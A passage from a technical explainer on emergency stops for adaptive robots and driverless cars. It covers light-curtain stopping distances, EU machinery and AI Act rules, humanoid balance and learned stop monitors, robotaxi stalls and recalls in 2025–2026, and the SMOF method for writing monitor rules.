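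The humanoid cell needs far more room. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total time at about 1.1 seconds, including up to one second for the robot to reach a balanced standstill. At walking speed, that is 1.76 metres before adding the allowance *C*, which is longer than the short side of the robot's 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. Even this may be too little, because the 1.1 seconds appears to include only 39 milliseconds for the radio link to the robot, but the system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. With the longer delay, the total is 1.27 seconds and the distance is 2.04 metres.

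The formula also assumes the dangerous machine stays in one place. If the fetching robot drove towards the curtain at 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 1.05 metres in the 1.2 seconds it took to stop, and a person would walk 1.92 metres towards it in that time. The two would need almost three metres between them, and few workshops have that much room beside every bench, though a slower robot would need much less.

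Learning can also make the calculation wrong. If an updated policy swings the arm faster, the arm takes longer to stop, but the light curtain is still where it was installed. A person could then reach the arm before it stops, even if every part of the chain works correctly. The contents list in BSI's edition of ISO 10218-1:2025 includes safety functions for limiting stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory method for measuring both. With such a limit outside the learned policy, the curtain can still be far enough from the arm after an update.

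### Why the robot stays stopped

A light curtain detects a person only while they are crossing its beams. Once they have walked through, the beams are clear again. If the arm restarted then, the person would be standing next to it.

The stop therefore latches, meaning it stays in force after its trigger has gone. In the humanoid cell, an operator has to clear the curtain or release the emergency button and then confirm the reset on a control panel. Similarly, under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. Whoever restarts a machine should also be able to see that nobody is in the danger zone, unless the control system prevents a start while someone is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to get away before it starts.

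Latching makes each stop last much longer than the braking itself. The arm comes to rest in half a second, but someone then has to notice, walk over, look inside the fence and restart the job. If that takes two minutes and people cross the curtain 12 times in an eight-hour shift, the workshop loses 24 minutes of the arm's work, or 5% of the shift. Better brakes would save floor space but almost none of this time. A single false alarm at night might leave an unattended robot idle until morning.

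Interrupting a job can cause further delay. Ding and colleagues note that a stop during handling may leave the workpiece in an uncertain position. A learned policy may then have to continue from a half-finished grasp that its training hardly covered, so a person may need to clear the gripper first.

The Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without a manual reset or other intervention, provided that this does not create a hazard. This exception is hard to apply with a light curtain that people can walk through, because the controller cannot detect whether they have left the danger zone. It would be easier to justify with a sensor that covers the whole zone.

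### No diagnosis needed

The light curtain stops the arm without anyone having to work out why it was moving as it was, and the physical limits described earlier don't require a diagnosis either. This is the best argument for stops on adaptive robots, because the part of the robot that adapts is not part of the chain that stops it.

Retraining the policy can make a learned detector's threshold out of date, but it does not change the contactors' failure rate as long as the policy cannot rewrite the safety settings. The Machinery Regulation forbids such rewriting where it could create a hazard.

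The argument has two limits. First, the trigger, like the switches, has to be independent of the policy. This is easy to arrange for an arm behind a fence but harder for the fetching robot, which brings parts to people, because stopping whenever anyone came near would prevent most deliveries. Second, because the chain stops the robot without diagnosing the cause, it will interrupt a useful adjustment as readily as a fault.

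### What EU law requires

The new EU rules on stopping did not yet apply to robots in early December 2026. The old Machinery Directive covers machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation covers those placed on the market from 20 January. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* confirms that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between them.

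Annex III of the European Union's Regulation sets out three kinds of stop, which do not quite match those in ISO 10218:

- Normal stop: every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop. This control takes priority over the start controls, and the motors must lose their energy supply once the machine has stopped.
- Operational stop: a machine may keep its motors powered for operational reasons, but it must then monitor and maintain the standstill. This is the closest match to category 2.
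- Emergency stop: the device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it must back up other safeguards without replacing them. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are exempt, as are machines on which the device would not reduce the risk.

Following ISO 10218 is one way to show compliance. IBF Solutions reports that since 7 September 2026, a robot that meets the 2025 edition has been presumed to satisfy those requirements of the old Directive that the standard covers, but the Directive has only weeks left in force. The standard covers only workplaces closed to the public, and a table in BSI's edition marks the Directive's extra requirements for mobile machinery as "not covered". The fetching robot's arm may therefore fall under ISO 10218, but its moving base needs other standards. Official guidance on the new Regulation has also been slow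 to arrive. An expert group approved the first chapters, including one on the safety of control systems, on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

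Article 14 is no longer due to apply directly to AI in machinery from the second date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

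AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing, and if the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. Some manufacturers in these categories can avoid the assessment by following approved standards, but their AI still counts as high-risk. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet these conditions for now, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). For most robots, the duty to provide a stop will therefore come from machinery law.

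### The assumption behind cutting power

Cutting power gives a strong guarantee because a machine at rest with its brakes on needs no energy or computation to stay still. Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive assumption" for the idea that a machine without power is harmless. The contactors in the Siemens example are so easy to certify because, under this assumption, they only have to open.

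The assumption is sound for the shelf-filling arm as long as its brakes hold, but doubtful for the fetching robot's gripper. If the gripper's fingers go slack without power, they drop the part, and the Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not drop anything it is holding, even in a power failure. A spring that keeps the fingers closed would prevent the drop, but it would also keep them closed on a trapped hand.

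The Regulation allows a better response, because an emergency stop may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. Opening the fingers could be one, but it needs power. It would free a trapped hand, but it would also drop a heavy part held above someone's foot, so the robot would need to detect what it was holding. Cutting power does not make a walking robot safe if the robot falls without it.

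## Legged robots, which fall if power is cut

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power while walking, it collapses, unlike the shelf-filling arm, whose brakes hold it still. Locking the walking robot's joints would not reliably prevent the fall, because a robot frozen in mid-step can tip over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms. If such a robot's centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it hits the floor with about as much energy as a 46-kilogram sack dropped from one metre.

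To stop safely, a walking robot therefore has to stand balanced, with its sensors, computer and motors all working. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable end state that a machine must actively reach. The stop then depends on the controller that may be at fault. If a monitor raises an alarm because the balancing program is misreading a sensor, the same program still has to bring the robot to a stand. The arm behind the fence could stop safely without anyone knowing what had gone wrong, but a walking robot lacks much of that advantage.

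*Built for the Real World* describes a version of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, with a safety controller outside the robot. If communication failed, the robot would fall. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a controlled (category 1) stop. The controller's safety functions meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). The company still judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept those robots behind barriers.

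### Where certification ends

Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap", because a balancing robot violates the fail-passive assumption behind the safety standards. They found the gap by building everything around the robot from certified components and checking which problems remained. Their robot, a Unitree G1, walks between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor encloses most of the workspace, and a light curtain covers the open side.

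The chain resembles the one that protects the shelf-filling arm up to the safety controller, but has no contactors after it. The safety controller sends the stop order by radio to industrial control software on the robot's computer, and this software commands the walking policy to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The robot also stands still if the radio messages stop arriving.

Established methods can estimate how often the curtain, the button and the safety controller would fail, but the computer and walking policy inside the robot cannot be certified. The computer is ordinary hardware without a safety rating, and the policy belongs to the manufacturer. Nobody has established how often the policy fails dangerously, how many of its faults it detects or how it behaves when one occurs. Without a failure rate for the robot's part of the safety chain, nobody can calculate one for the whole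 chain.

The type of stop is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off. The G1 needs power for as long as it stands, so its stop is closer to category 2, which keeps the power on.

They tested what happens when the radio link fails by switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a cable and halting the safety controller, three times each. The robot reached a balanced stand in all 12 trials, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The slowest stop took longer than the 1.1 seconds they allow as the worst case when someone breaks a beam. Twelve trials are weak evidence about falls. If 22% of such stops ended in a fall, 12 stops in a row without one would still happen about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% end in a fall would take about 300 stops in a row without one.

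### Why a harder stop can be less safe

Braking the shelf-filling arm harder stops it sooner, which is nearly always what a person nearby needs. But braking a humanoid too hard can make it fall, by pushing it past the point where its balance controller can recover, so the safest stop for a humanoid is the quickest one it can make without falling.

The limit depends on speed. A walking robot comes to rest by putting a foot far enough ahead of its moving body. A simple model that treats the robot as a weight on top of a light leg gives the distance as

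*d* = *v* × √(*h*/*g*)

where *v* is the forward speed, *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, *d* is 8 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second and 16 centimetres at 0.6. If the robot's toes reach 10 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, it can stop where it is from the lower speed, but from the higher speed it has to take another step. An order to freeze at once would topple it.

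How quickly a legged robot can stop also depends on when in its stride the order arrives. Ding and colleagues point out that a robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor but generally has to finish the step first if one foot is in the air. The distance between the curtain and the robot must allow for the slowest case, because a person may cross the curtain at any point in the stride.

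Even after a legged robot has stopped successfully and is standing still, a software fault, a lost sensor signal or a hard shove can make it fall. Until someone can quantify that risk, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting walking speed to a level from which the balance controller can recover, and adding physical protection against falls.

A legged robot can also sit down. Agility designed its newest humanoid, Digit 5, to work near people without barriers, and it can stop or sit to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A seated robot has a shorter distance to fall, but it must keep its balance while sitting down, and a person may reach it before it finishes.

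### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a stop can fail, it helps to know beforehand when it would. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to estimate this from moment to moment. They began with a fixed fallback controller that brings a G1 to an upright stance with both feet planted and the arms in a default position. For any state *x*, meaning the robot's posture, motion and place in the room, they define

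*V*(*x*) = the probability that the fallback controller, taking over in state *x*, reaches this stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way

A state counts as stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold *α*. If *α* is 0.95, a state from which one stop in ten fails does not qualify. The stoppable states form the safe-stoppable envelope. Its size depends on both the robot and the fallback controller, so a better controller would enlarge it.

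Exact calculation of *V* is impractical for a robot with 29 joints that keeps making and breaking contact with the floor. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on examples, which they produced in four steps:

1. They recorded the robot at its normal task of taking an object from a conveyor cart, walking to another area and releasing it.
2. They picked a moment from the recording and loaded that state into a simulator.
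3. They let the fallback controller take over in the simulator and labelled the state safe if the robot reached the stance without incident, and unsafe if it fell or hit something.
4. They trained the network to predict the label from the state.

The simulator matters because nobody can put a real robot back into the same mid-step position on demand, and failed stops would damage it. Each label is a yes or a no, but the network can still learn a probability. If 90 of 100 nearly identical states are safe, an output of 0.9 minimises the training penalty. However, Sun and colleagues weight the labels to make up for the shortage of unsafe states, which shifts the output. If unsafe labels counted three times as much as safe ones, the output for the same 100 states would be 0.75. It is therefore best treated as a score, not a probability, and its threshold needs testing.

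Most moments in a run teach the network little because stopping from them is easy. The method, called PRISM, concentrates on the difficult ones near the boundary of the envelope. It starts with three runs, sampled evenly in time. In each later round, it measures the current monitor's errors on a separate set of labelled states and marks out the region where they exceed a high percentile. It then adds three new runs and draws states from the mixture

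*p*(*x*) = (1 − *β*) × *p*_normal(*x*) + *β* × *p*_difficult(*x*)

The first part covers the whole task and the second covers the difficult region. With *β* at 0.5, half the samples would come from the difficult region. In practice, PRISM samples the difficult stretches of a run at short intervals and the rest at long ones, then retrains the network.

### How often the monitor was wrong

The most dangerous error is to call an unsafe state safe. The table compares PRISM with even sampling, both in simulation and on recordings from a real G1:

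| Test and sampling method | Training runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation, even | 30 | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulation, even | 54 | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Real G1, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Real G1, even | 20 | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
| Real G1, even | 33 | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

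In simulation, PRISM performed nearly as well as even sampling of the same 54 runs, with 42% fewer labels. Its advantage on the real robot is less clear. Compared with even sampling of 33 runs, it missed slightly fewer unsafe states but wrongly flagged many more safe ones, and a stricter threshold might have had the same effect. The threshold strongly affects both kinds of error. In another simulated test, the most cautious setting missed only 0.6% of unsafe states but flagged 38% of safe ones, while the least cautious missed 18.5% of unsafe states and flagged 1.1% of safe ones.

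The real-robot test used five runs that were not in the monitor's training data. If about 35% of their states were unsafe, as in that data, roughly one in 23 of the states the monitor classified as safe was unsafe. The correct labels came from replaying the recorded states in the simulator, so the test shows how well the monitor agrees with simulated stops, but not how the physical robot would have stopped.

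In the unsafe states, the upper body typically hit something while the legs stood still, because the fallback controller moves the arms to their default position without accounting for the surroundings. Most of these states had little to do with balance, so the danger score rose while the robot was picking up or putting down the object and stayed low while it walked. The monitor seems to have learned mainly where an arm would hit something, which is useful but gives little evidence of how well it can predict falls.

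Sun and colleagues came closer to addressing that question in a simulated test where they increased the friction of the floor. The fallback controller's hard braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet, which would have slipped slightly on a normal floor. The monitor had not learned this kind of failure, and the share of unsafe states it classified as safe rose from 11% to 25%.

### Holding a stop back or bringing it forward

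Sun and colleagues intend the monitor to hold back a requested stop if stopping at that moment would probably cause a fall or a collision. They also intend it to trigger a stop during normal work, before the robot enters a state from which it could no longer stop safely.

The monitor's two jobs, triggering stops and delaying them, conflict when the estimated probability that a stop will succeed is low. Suppose the G1 leans over the conveyor and the estimate drops from 0.98 to 0.90. A stop would still probably succeed, so this is a good time to trigger one. If the estimate has already fallen to 0.2, a stop would probably drive an arm into the conveyor, so the robot should pull the arm back first. The paper's rule has a single threshold and triggers a stop whenever the estimate is below it. A monitor with both jobs would need a higher threshold for triggering a stop and a lower one for delaying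 it. Sun and colleagues leave the switching logic to future work and suggest adding recovery controllers that steer the robot back into the envelope before it stops.

Delaying a stop can also be dangerous. If a person is two metres away, the robot has time to finish a step, but if its hand is about to strike someone, an immediate stop may be better even at the risk of a fall. The monitor estimates only whether the stop will succeed, so something else has to estimate what will happen to the person before the robot stops.

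The single-threshold rule could also prevent many of the pickups. Reaching for the object regularly takes the G1 into states that the monitor classifies as unsafe, and the monitor would always stop the robot before it reached them. Raising fewer alarms would only hide the problem. A fallback controller that pulled the arm clear of the conveyor would solve it, and Sun and colleagues propose using the failures they find to improve the controller in this way.

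### Why 99% accuracy does not certify a stop

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2 because, at a cautious threshold, it recognises more than 99% of unsafe states. Ding and colleagues, whose later paper shares three authors with Sun's, accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk of a failed stop, but conclude that a probability learned from data does not by itself provide the failure rate that certification requires.

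The later paper has the better argument. For a safety function in constant use, SIL 2 allows fewer than 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours. Suppose a robot enters an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor misses 0.6% of these states, as in the best simulated result. It would then miss six million per billion hours. A miss does harm only if something then requires a stop, but this would have to happen after fewer than one in 6,000 misses to stay within the limit. The monitor's errors are also systematic, unlike the random failures of worn contacts. If it misclassifies a certain posture beside the conveyor, it will probably do so every time the robot adopts that posture.

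However, failures per hour are arguably a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall without any component having failed. Its balance depends on what it is doing, the floor and any push it receives. Prather and Keller make this reasonable argument in the report of a humanoid study group at the IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards. They favour measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under stated conditions, and they point to driverless vehicles, where engineers already analyse dangers that arise without a malfunction. By that standard, the probability of a successful stop is the right kind of quantity, but the evidence for it would have to include many stops by physical robots on the floors and with the loads that they meet at work.

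### Standards for robots that balance

The IEEE group found in 2025 that no published standard measured the balance of humanoids, which left each manufacturer to prove that its robot was safe enough. Prather and Keller recommend developing several things together:

- Shared tests, such as pushing a standing robot, sending it over uneven ground with a load, or toppling it on purpose to see how it recovers.
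- Minimum scores on the tests that matter for safety, with stricter ones for places where the robot may meet the public.
- Measures of stability that the robot can compute while it works, so that it can react before it loses its balance.
- Rules for the falls that happen anyway, since no balance controller is perfect.

Tests cannot cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance, so the group also wants measures that apply to any task. It gives one example, which it does not recommend as a requirement: a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height. When someone enters the zone, the robot puts both feet on the floor and adopts a pose from which it would fall away from the person. For a humanoid of average height, the zone would cover more than eight square metres, nearly three times the floor area that the shelf-filling arm's curtain takes up.

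In *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), Jin reported a first international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests measure performance, but a robot that climbs stairs well may still fall if someone orders it to stop halfway up.

The dedicated safety standard will be ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. The text is at the committee-draft stage, when the responsible technical committee reviews it. Under the procedure in ISO (2025), at least 75% of the national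 bodies voting must then approve it as a draft standard and again as a final draft.

Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it would be published in about mid-2028. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so for more than a year manufacturers will probably have no dedicated standard to follow when showing that their robots stop safely.

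China's industry ministry opened a consultation for 3 to 9 December 2026 on whether to start work on several mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids and another on their electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the news agency Xinhua). Requirements for how a humanoid should stop are therefore still some way off.

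## Driverless cars that stop in traffic

A driverless car stays upright without power, so stopping it is mechanically much easier than stopping a humanoid. The harder problem is where to stop, because other drivers may hit a car standing in a motorway lane, and a car standing at a junction can hold up an ambulance.

For road vehicles, the term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, an industry document that sorts driving automation into levels. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest risk available. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. A level 4 car should reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver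 would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

### Where a car can stop

A car in trouble can stop in its lane, pull over at the roadside or drive on to a safer place, such as its depot. The further it has to go, the more of its driving ability it needs. Cruise (2024), a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis (robotaxis), matched its responses to the ability that remained:

| Condition of the car | Response |
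|---|---|
| Minor fault, full driving ability | Keeps working until the end of the day |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| Reduced driving performance | Pulls over at the roadside and parks |
| Main driving system partly lost | Slows gradually on a backup system and stops clear of junctions |
| Main driving system wholly lost | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

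The most serious faults therefore make the car stop in the most dangerous places. This is hard to avoid, but the danger of stopping in lane also depends on the road. If a driver coming up behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, they need about 27 metres to stop from 40 kilometres per hour and about 106 metres from 100. A stop in lane may be tolerable on a straight city street but very dangerous just past a bend on a motorway.

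### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

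The software could also ask a remote worker for confirmation before the car crossed an intersection. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars idled while they waited. Fortune reported that some failed to cross and others stopped in the middle of the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Other accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure more likely counts stops, since one car could stop several times and 1,500 cars would be half of Waymo's national fleet of about 3,000.

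At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. People had to go out and move more than 60 cars. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

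### When many cars request help at once

This could happen without a fault in any car. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. For a single car at a dark signal, requesting confirmation causes a short wait and may prevent a collision.

The wait grows when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 remote workers are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening, ten requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. In March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for its whole fleet, or one for every 43 cars, and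 presumably not all of them worked at the same time.

The real queue may have been harder to clear than this calculation suggests, because stationary cars also block the cars behind them. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams. Answering a request from the car at the back doesn't help until the car in front has moved, so a system that handles each car separately can use its limited answers on the wrong cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which could have caused further delays, although Waymo itself attributes the delays to the backlog.

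Many of the requests were probably false alarms, since the cars could cross most dark signals safely. The false alarms here reduced safety as well as availability, because the people who needed the ambulance and the fire engines had to wait.

Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that a car at a dark signal doesn't have to request confirmation. It has also given hotline staff more training and begun to sort operational problems by urgency. The company told the city's supervisors that it could bring in more staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line where emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

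Notifying the fleet is the most promising of these changes because it reduces the number of requests, whereas extra staff only allow more requests to be handled before a queue forms. But the notice also removes a human check from every car at once, so if the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, many cars could make the same mistake on the same evening. Waymo could also limit how long a car waits in a live lane. If no answer came within, say, a minute, the car could pull over if the way to the kerb was clear.

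### A car that should have stayed where it was

Pulling over can itself injure someone. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the next few seconds from the robotaxi's data in an analysis that Cruise filed with a state regulator. Times run from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

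- 0 seconds: the car, which has just begun to brake, hits the pedestrian at 30 kilometres per hour.
- 0.23 seconds: its left front wheel runs over her.
- 1.78 seconds: the car comes to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds: it moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
- 5.8 seconds: the software registers a mismatch between the rotation of one rear wheel and that of the others, and orders a stop.
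- 8.8 seconds: the car comes to rest after dragging her about six metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman, citing the same analysis, argues that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. They agree that it should not have moved afterwards.

Two errors set the car moving. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the car's position.

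On Cruise's fault scale, the car was fit to drive when it moved off. It had no relevant hardware or software malfunction, but its software had lost track of the pedestrian, a problem that a scale based on remaining driving ability does not cover. Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. A short wait would have let them intervene. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured a quick pullover because its cars had been criticised for blocking traffic.

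The wheel mismatch probably prevented a worse injury, since without it the car might have driven on for up to 30 metres. The software never identified the cause of the mismatch but, as with the physical limits described earlier, it did not need to in order to stop the car.

A single policy could have kept the Cruise car where it was and moved many of the cars that stopped in the power cut. After any impact, a car would stay where it is until a person has checked the scene. If it has hit nothing and has a clear path to the kerb, it would move out of the traffic. Requests that follow a collision must also go to the front of the queue, or somebody trapped under a car could wait behind hundreds of routine questions about traffic lights.

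### Further stalls in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). They said nobody was injured. According to Reuters (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over. The shared cause seems to have been the company's own system, rather than the city's power supply as in San Francisco.

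Dozens of Waymo cars then stalled in San Francisco on 4 July, in gridlock after a fireworks display. Several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), and a car with an empty battery can't move even after the traffic clears. A single car in the wrong place can also do harm. On 1 March, one Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

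### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble of 2026 came from cars that failed to stop. Its cars drove into motorway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven more drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June, Waymo decided to issue a recall. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other motorway hazards.

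The problem returned in the autumn, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three cars entered a coned-off section of US Route 101. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by 17 November the company had paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas.

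On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where the company reported no collisions or injuries but was still working on a remedy. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

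In the hand-signal collision, as in the Cruise case, the software lost track of a person who was still there. The collision also shows why the light curtain's stop latches. An officer's order to stop should likewise stay in force until the officer, or someone else with authority, lifts it.

These incidents show the risk of fixing the power-cut problem by making cars less likely to stop in general. Such cars might block fewer ambulances at dark junctions, but they might also drive through a line of cones and hit a road worker.

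### Stops with a shared cause

Cars in a fleet share software, maps, remote staff and often the same streets, so their stops are not independent. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic in any hour. On average, one car stops per hour. If the stops were independent, ten or more would occur in the same hour only about once in a thousand years.

If a shared cause, such as a power cut, also stopped 100 cars at once in one hour out of every 10,000, the average would rise by just 1%, from 1 to 1.01 stops per hour. But the city would now have an hour with ten or more stops, and a blocked road network, about every 14 months. A safety record that gives only the average per car would barely change. The calculation for the two contactors allowed for shared faults for the same reason.

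Operators therefore need to know how many cars could stop in one district at once, as well as how often each one stops. They can test this by simulating a power cut, a failed mobile network or a faulty update, then counting the cars left in live lanes and timing how long each waits for help. If too many cars would be stranded, operators can limit how many enter the affected district or send some to park before a queue forms. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and mass obstructions, with local officials involved. A US government advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended similar planning in late 2024, a year before the San Francisco power cut.

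## Limiting the robot instead of stopping it, and letting it resume

Many of the stops described so far lasted longer than the danger that caused them. The shelf-filling arm stands idle until someone resets it, and many of the robotaxis in San Francisco waited for permission to cross junctions they could have crossed safely. A monitor can shorten such interruptions by slowing the robot or blocking a single movement, and by letting the robot resume on its own. Its rules have to be strict enough to prevent accidents but loose enough for the robot to do its job, and engineers who write them by hand can easily make them too strict or too loose.

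### Searching for rules that are safe and permissive

SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, is a method and a software tool for finding rules that meet both aims. The French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS developed it for monitors that are independent of the robot's control program. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2016), in *SMOF*, applied it to a factory robot with an arm on a mobile base, much like the fetching robot. The method has five steps:

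1. Engineers list the hazards and turn each one that the monitor can handle into a condition that must always hold, such as "the base stays below 1 metre per second while the arm is extended".
2. They sort the robot's possible states, as far as the monitor can observe them. A state that breaks the condition is catastrophic, and the method treats it as irreversible. Between the safe states and the catastrophic ones lie warning states, which the robot cannot avoid passing through on the way to catastrophe.
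3. They make this margin wide enough for the worst case, given how quickly the robot can change state and how long the monitor takes to detect the change and react.
4. They describe the available interventions, such as braking the base or blocking the arm, including what each does and when it works.
5. A program assigns interventions to warning states until it has cut every path from a warning state to a catastrophic one.

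Suppose the fetching robot can speed up by 1.5 metres per second every second, and the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect a problem and apply the brakes. The robot can gain 0.3 metres per second in that time, so with a limit of 1 metre per second, the warning states begin at 0.7 metres per second. If the monitor took 0.4 seconds, they would begin at 0.4 metres per second, and the robot would have to work more slowly only because its monitor was slower.

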